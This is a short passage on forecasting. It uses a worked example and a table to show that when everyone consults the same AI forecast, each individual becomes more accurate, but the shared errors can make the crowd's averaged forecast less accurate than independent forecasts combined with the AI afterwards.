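A simple calculation shows what could happen if everyone consults the same model. Suppose a hundred people each have a squared error of 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.2, and one AI forecast is available to all of them. The AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, which is a generous assumption given Spiro's finding. People who consult the AI give its forecast the weight that maximizes their own accuracy. The table shows the results for an AI as accurate as one person and for a much more accurate one.

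| Squared error of | AI's own error is 1 | AI's own error is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One person who doesn't consult the AI | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One person who consults the AI | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Average of 100 people who don't consult it | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Average of 100 people who all consult it | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Average of 100 people who don't consult it, combined with the AI | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In both cases, consulting the AI makes every individual far more accurate. But the weaker AI makes the crowd less accurate, because all hundred forecasts now share the AI's error, which averaging can't remove. The error correlation between two people rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which lowers the maximum effective number of forecasters from 5 to 1.7. With the better AI, the crowd improves only slightly.

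In both columns, the crowd does best when people forecast on their own and the organiser adds the AI's forecast afterwards, with a weight of 17% for the weaker AI and 41% for the better one. The AI's error then enters the result once, at a fixed weight, rather than again through each person's forecast. An organiser can approximate this by collecting people's forecasts before showing them any AI output, but it is hard to stop them from asking a model first, especially if they are rewarded for individual accuracy.
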